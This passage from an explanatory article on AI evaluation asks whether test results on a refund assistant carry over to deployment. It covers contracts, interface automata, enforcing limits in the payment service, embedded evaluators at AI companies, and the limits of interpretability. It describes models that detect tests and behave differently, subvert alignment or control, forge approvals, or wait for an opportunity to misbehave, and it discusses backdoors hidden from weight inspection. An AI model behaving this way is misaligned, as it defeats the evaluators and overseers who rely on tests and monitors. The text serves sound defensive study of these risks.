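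Training can make the problem worse. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about earlier OpenAI models, the share of runs with signs of awareness rises from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of a single training run. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a more specific cause. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios very similar to some of its tests. During that training, the share of those tests in which the model said it was being evaluated rose from 20% to 80%. A shop that trains its assistant on its own test conversations would risk the same result and should keep some of them out of the training data.

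The shop could also measure the effect of awareness directly. It could take replayed customer conversations, add an obvious sign of a test to a random half of them, such as a customer called "Test User 1", and compare the rates of wrongful refunds. Adding a sign to a realistic conversation is easier than removing every sign from an artificial one. A difference between the halves would show how much that sign matters and in which direction. If there is no difference, the assistant may still react to some other sign that the shop hasn't thought of. Comparing runs in which the assistant mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would be misleading, because the requests that arouse suspicion are probably different from the others.

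## How can an evaluator argue that a result carries over?

Suppose the shop wants to promise its insurer that the refund assistant never refunds more than 100 dollars without approval. To show that the test results support this promise, the shop needs an argument that the insurer can check step by step, so that if the promise later turns out to be false, they can find the step that was wrong.

AI companies rarely offer such arguments about their most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify, and worries that plans to "verify" and "audit" them are premature. Cotra is writing about the risk that humanity loses control of AI, which nobody has a settled way to measure and which is much harder to state exactly than a refund limit.

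### Six steps

An evaluator can use the following steps to build an argument about one system from the theory of interfaces. The steps are not an established procedure, and they rely on theorems from work on other kinds of software.

1. Write down both interfaces, the one used in the tests and the one customers will use, with the contexts and records of each.
2. State the claim and its kind, such as a safety property, a liveness property, a comparison between runs or a failure rate.
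3. Give the embedding, or admit that there is none.
4. List what deployment adds.
5. Name the admissible class and the evidence for it.
6. Choose a remedy for each gap.

In the first step, the shop has to decide where the system ends. If the system is the assistant alone, the records list the commands it sends. If the system also includes the payment service, the records list the payments that go out, which are what the insurer cares about. A command for 500 dollars that the service rejects would violate a claim about the assistant alone but not one about the larger system.

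Stating the claim exactly also shows that "above 100 dollars" could refer to a single command or to the total for an order. On the first reading, the assistant could refund 180 dollars without approval as two payments of 90 dollars. The shop therefore promises that unapproved refunds on one order never add up to more than 100 dollars. This is a safety claim, because a single unapproved payment that takes the total past 100 dollars refutes it.

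The kind of claim also affects how to count results. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, the model that plays the user can roll a conversation back and try a different approach, so one scenario may have several branches. The researchers separately measure whether a behaviour occurs on the last branch, whether it occurs on any branch, and the share of branches on which it occurs. To claim that a behaviour never occurs, the shop needs to check every branch, since a bad refund on an abandoned branch is still something the assistant did.

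The shop can find what deployment adds by comparing the two set-ups item by item: tools, permissions, prompts, memory, session length, and who can send text to the assistant. Singapore AISI suggests asking which risks the existing safeguards don't address and which would appear if a safeguard failed. It also warns about tools that return malformed results or stop responding, which might lead the shop to notice that its mock payment service has never timed out.

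Evaluators can easily leave the admissible class unstated. "The assistant never sends a command that contradicts its message" describes such a class, but as P and Q showed, no collection of texts can justify it. If the shop has no evidence for the statement from how the system is built, it should call it an assumption and let the insurer decide whether to accept it.

### Four remedies and their costs

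The most direct remedy is to test at the deployment interface. The shop would run whole conversations with memory and tools, using an isolated copy of the payment service, and record everything that happens. According to Singapore AISI, evaluators may need special software to connect to the system, permission to handle confidential data, and experts who can tell whether an answer is right. Outsiders may also have to rebuild the interface. Souly and colleagues, for example, learned how Claude Code's tools and context management work by intercepting the requests it sent to Anthropic. Even then, the shop can run only a finite number of tests, and the assistant may recognise them as tests, although building them from production data makes them harder to recognise.

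The shop could instead restrict deployment to what it has tested. If it has tested only single questions with the payment service disconnected, it can start a fresh session for every question and leave the service disconnected. Ordinary code can enforce this, so the argument is strong and easy to check. But the product is less useful, since the assistant can discuss refunds but not issue them. The restriction also has to stay in place, and a colleague who connects a new tool six months later may not know that the safety argument depended on its absence.

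Recording more during tests helps when the coarse records leave out something important. The extra records could include tool calls, the state of the database, what the assistant stores in memory, and activity inside the model. They are often easy to collect, but Singapore AISI counts interpreting them reliably at scale among the open problems of system testing. The evaluator also needs something to compare the logs with. If an agent has to follow a fixed workflow, its tool calls should match the prescribed sequence. If it can choose its own route, an exact comparison would mark correct solutions as wrong, so it makes more sense to check milestones, such as whether the right file changed. More detailed records still cover only the situations tested, so even a complete log of single-question tests won't show what the assistant does when a customer asks for the third time.

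Finally, the shop can release the assistant in stages, perhaps starting with 1% of customers and a refund limit of 20 dollars, and use software to watch for broken assumptions as well as failures. If the tests covered conversations of up to ten messages and three error codes from the payment service, an eleventh message or a different error code should raise an alarm, even if the assistant handled it well. The shop then learns that its argument no longer applies before anything has gone wrong.

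Any failures in a staged release affect the first customers, so it suits failures that the shop can notice quickly and undo. It gives little protection against rare failures, because the same numerical limits apply to what a clean run can show, whether with early customers or in tests. A system that waits for a valuable opportunity to misbehave would also behave well through all the small stages.

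### Contracts between the parts of a system

The theory behind restriction comes from engineers who wanted to check the parts of a large system separately. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair $(A, G)$. The assumption $A$ is the set of runs in which the context behaves as expected, and the guarantee $G$ is the set of runs in which the part does its job. If $M$ is the set of all runs that the part allows, it satisfies the contract when

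$$M \cap A \subseteq G$$

Let $E$ be the set of runs that the real context allows. If $E \subseteq A$, then

$$M \cap E \subseteq M \cap A \subseteq G$$

so the guarantee holds for every run of the part in that context. For the shop, tests provide evidence that the assistant satisfies its contract, and restrictions make sure that deployment meets the assumption. Suppose the contract assumes that every request comes through a form and that a session ends after five messages. If a customer finds a way to paste a long letter into the chat, the contract promises nothing about what follows.

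Sometimes the guarantees for two parts depend on each other. The assistant might forward only genuine requests as long as the approval desk records only genuine approvals, and vice versa. This circularity can be harmless for safety claims. If each part meets its guarantee for at least one step longer than the other has met its own, neither can be the first to fail. The same reasoning doesn't work for liveness claims. If each part is guaranteed to reply eventually only when the other does, both guarantees can hold even if neither part ever replies.

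In 2001, Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced interface automata, which express assumptions step by step. An interface automaton is a labelled transition system with inputs, outputs and internal steps. An implementation under ioco must accept every input at any time, but an interface automaton may omit inputs in some states. Omitting an input means the designer assumes the context won't send it in that state.

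When a designer joins two interface automata, some combined states may be illegal because one part can send a message that the other doesn't accept. De Alfaro and Henzinger call two parts compatible if at least one context can keep them out of all illegal states. To check this, the designer works backwards from the illegal states, adding every state from which the parts could reach one through their own outputs and internal steps, which no context can prevent. If the starting state isn't among them, the parts are compatible, and removing all these states leaves an automaton that describes what the two parts require of their context.

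Suppose the payment service accepts a refund command only after a manager's approval, while the assistant may send one as soon as a customer asks. Once a customer has asked, the assistant can reach an illegal state by itself, so the customer can only be sure of avoiding that state by not asking. The two parts are therefore compatible, but only if customers never ask for a refund.

The shop can solve this by placing a gate between them that accepts every refund command but forwards only approved ones. The shop can then model the assistant as a part that might send any command at any time, and check the design without having to understand the language model.

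De Alfaro and Henzinger's theory also has its own definition of refinement for replacing a part. The replacement must accept every input the old part accepted and may send only outputs the old part could have sent in the same situation. An assistant with a new email tool has a new output, so it is not a refinement of the old assistant, and the shop has to check again that it fits with the other parts.

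### The refund limit from end to end

The shop could argue for its promise from text tests alone, or it could build the limit into the payment service. In the second case, the service stores the total $t$ of unapproved refunds on each order, starting at zero. When an unapproved command for an amount $a > 0$ arrives, the service pays only if

$$t + a \le 100$$

and then adds $a$ to $t$. No payment can take $t$ above 100, so it stays within the limit whatever commands arrive. The service has to check and update the total in a single uninterrupted step. Otherwise two commands for 60 dollars that arrive together might both find a total of zero, and 120 dollars would go out.

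| Step | Text tests alone | Limit in the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Tested interface | One question, payment service disconnected; final text | Any series of commands and approvals sent to the service; payments |
| Deployment interface | Sessions with memory and live tools; messages, commands and payments | The same |
| Claim | Safety claim about payments | The same |
| Embedding | Exists if the live product can run with payments disconnected, but its record map deletes payments | None for the whole product; a contract for the service takes its place |
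| What deployment adds | Payments, longer conversations, memory, other tools | Other ways to move money |
| Admissible class | Assistants whose commands always match their texts; no evidence | Any assistant, joined to a service that runs the reviewed code; evidence from code review and access controls |
| Remedy | Test with tools, or restrict them | Block other routes to the money; protect approvals and the code |

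The contract for the service includes no assumptions about the assistant. In terms of the transfer criterion, every system in the admissible class satisfies the claim, including one that contains Q, so the promise no longer depends on testing the assistant. The shop still has to check the service, but the service is a short program that adds and compares numbers, so a proof or a complete test suite is realistic.

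The two arguments leave different gaps.

| Possible failure | Text tests alone | Limit in the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant declines in words but sends a large refund | Open | Closed |
| It gives in when a customer asks for the third time | Open | Closed |
| It follows the rules only when it detects a test | Open | Closed |
| It splits a large refund into small ones | Open | Closed |
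| It pays the customer through another tool | Open | Open until the shop blocks other routes |
| It creates its own approval | Open | Open until only managers' accounts can approve |
| A programmer removes the limit | Open | Open until every change requires a new review |
| It promises a customer 500 dollars but never pays | Tested for single questions | Open |

A broken promise to a customer doesn't violate the claim, but it could still harm the shop, so the text tests remain useful.

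The limit makes customers who are owed more than 100 dollars wait for a manager. If the manager approves every request without reading it, the claim remains true but the limit gives no protection. A faulty assistant could also refund 100 dollars on each of 1,000 orders, paying out 100,000 dollars without making the claim false, so the shop needs a second limit on the daily total. It should also log every command that the service rejects, because repeated attempts at large refunds suggest a fault that might show up somewhere less well protected.

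### Evaluators inside AI companies

An outside evaluator of a frontier model often can't complete these steps, because only the company knows how the model was trained and where it is already in use. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version shortly before release is not enough. Some of the gravest risks may arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally, and many depend on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company and have the same access as an employee.

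Anthropic began an arrangement of this kind in October 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Syzov (2026), which quotes the terms, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

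OpenAI followed in November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can sample saved versions of the model and read records of the run.

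Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce staff can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

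All these assessors have a finer interface than the public, which sees only their reports. Publication works like another record map that discards detail, so a reader can't always tell two very different investigations apart. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact other non-public information. Transluce may say whether such restrictions affected its conclusions, and the full version of its report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

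For METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see only part of the evidence for this judgement and have to trust METR about the rest.

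Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a related METR report on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would let a second group of readers see the finer record without making it public.

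Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should at least make different assessments easier to compare.

Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI comes closest to a structured argument. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes set out four claims for them to assess:

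- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use concerns past runs, so complete logs could settle it, provided an attempt would leave a visible sign in them. The claim about detectability covers part of that condition. If that claim is false, clean logs may be no more informative than the identical texts of P and Q.

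### Looking inside the model

A model's reasoning is easiest to detect when the model writes it down before acting. Even with the payment service disconnected, a written plan could show that Q was about to send a refund. But a model may leave steps out of its written reasoning, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that AI systems are losing some of the properties that make monitoring possible.

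Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators need information beyond inputs and outputs, since some hypotheses about a system fit all its test behaviour equally well. The model's internals are the obvious place to look, because two assistants that would behave differently in deployment must differ in their weights, software or stored information. At OpenAI, Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity to monitor training runs and find faults. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some.

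Interpretability methods, which try to explain what happens inside a model, are also partial observations. A probe might reduce millions of numbers to a single score for how likely the model is to send a refund. If $s$ is the internal state and $i(s)$ is the score, two states with the same $i(s)$ can still lead to different commands. Adding the score to the test record makes the interface finer, but the transfer criterion still requires the evaluator to show that no admissible system can produce clean behaviour and clean scores in the tests and then break the rule in deployment.

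Internal readings are also taken in particular contexts. If an assistant misbehaves only after it sees proof of deployment, the activity that leads to the bad command may never occur during testing. The weights must still contain whatever makes that behaviour possible, but inspecting them may not reveal it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor in some simple models even from someone who can see every weight. Even a successful reading can mislead. In the taxi study, a probe could usually identify the current intersection, yet the models trained on shortest paths failed badly after detours.

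The objection limits what internals can prove, but it is compatible with Santos-Grueiro's argument, which shows only that behaviour can be insufficient. Examining internals can still rule out some of the hypotheses that behaviour leaves open. To make this evidence part of a checkable argument, the evaluator should report how often the method misses deliberately planted faults and in which contexts it was tried.

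A shop that rents its model through an API can't take such readings. It doesn't need them for the refund limit, because the payment service rejects any unapproved refund above the limit, whatever happens inside the model.
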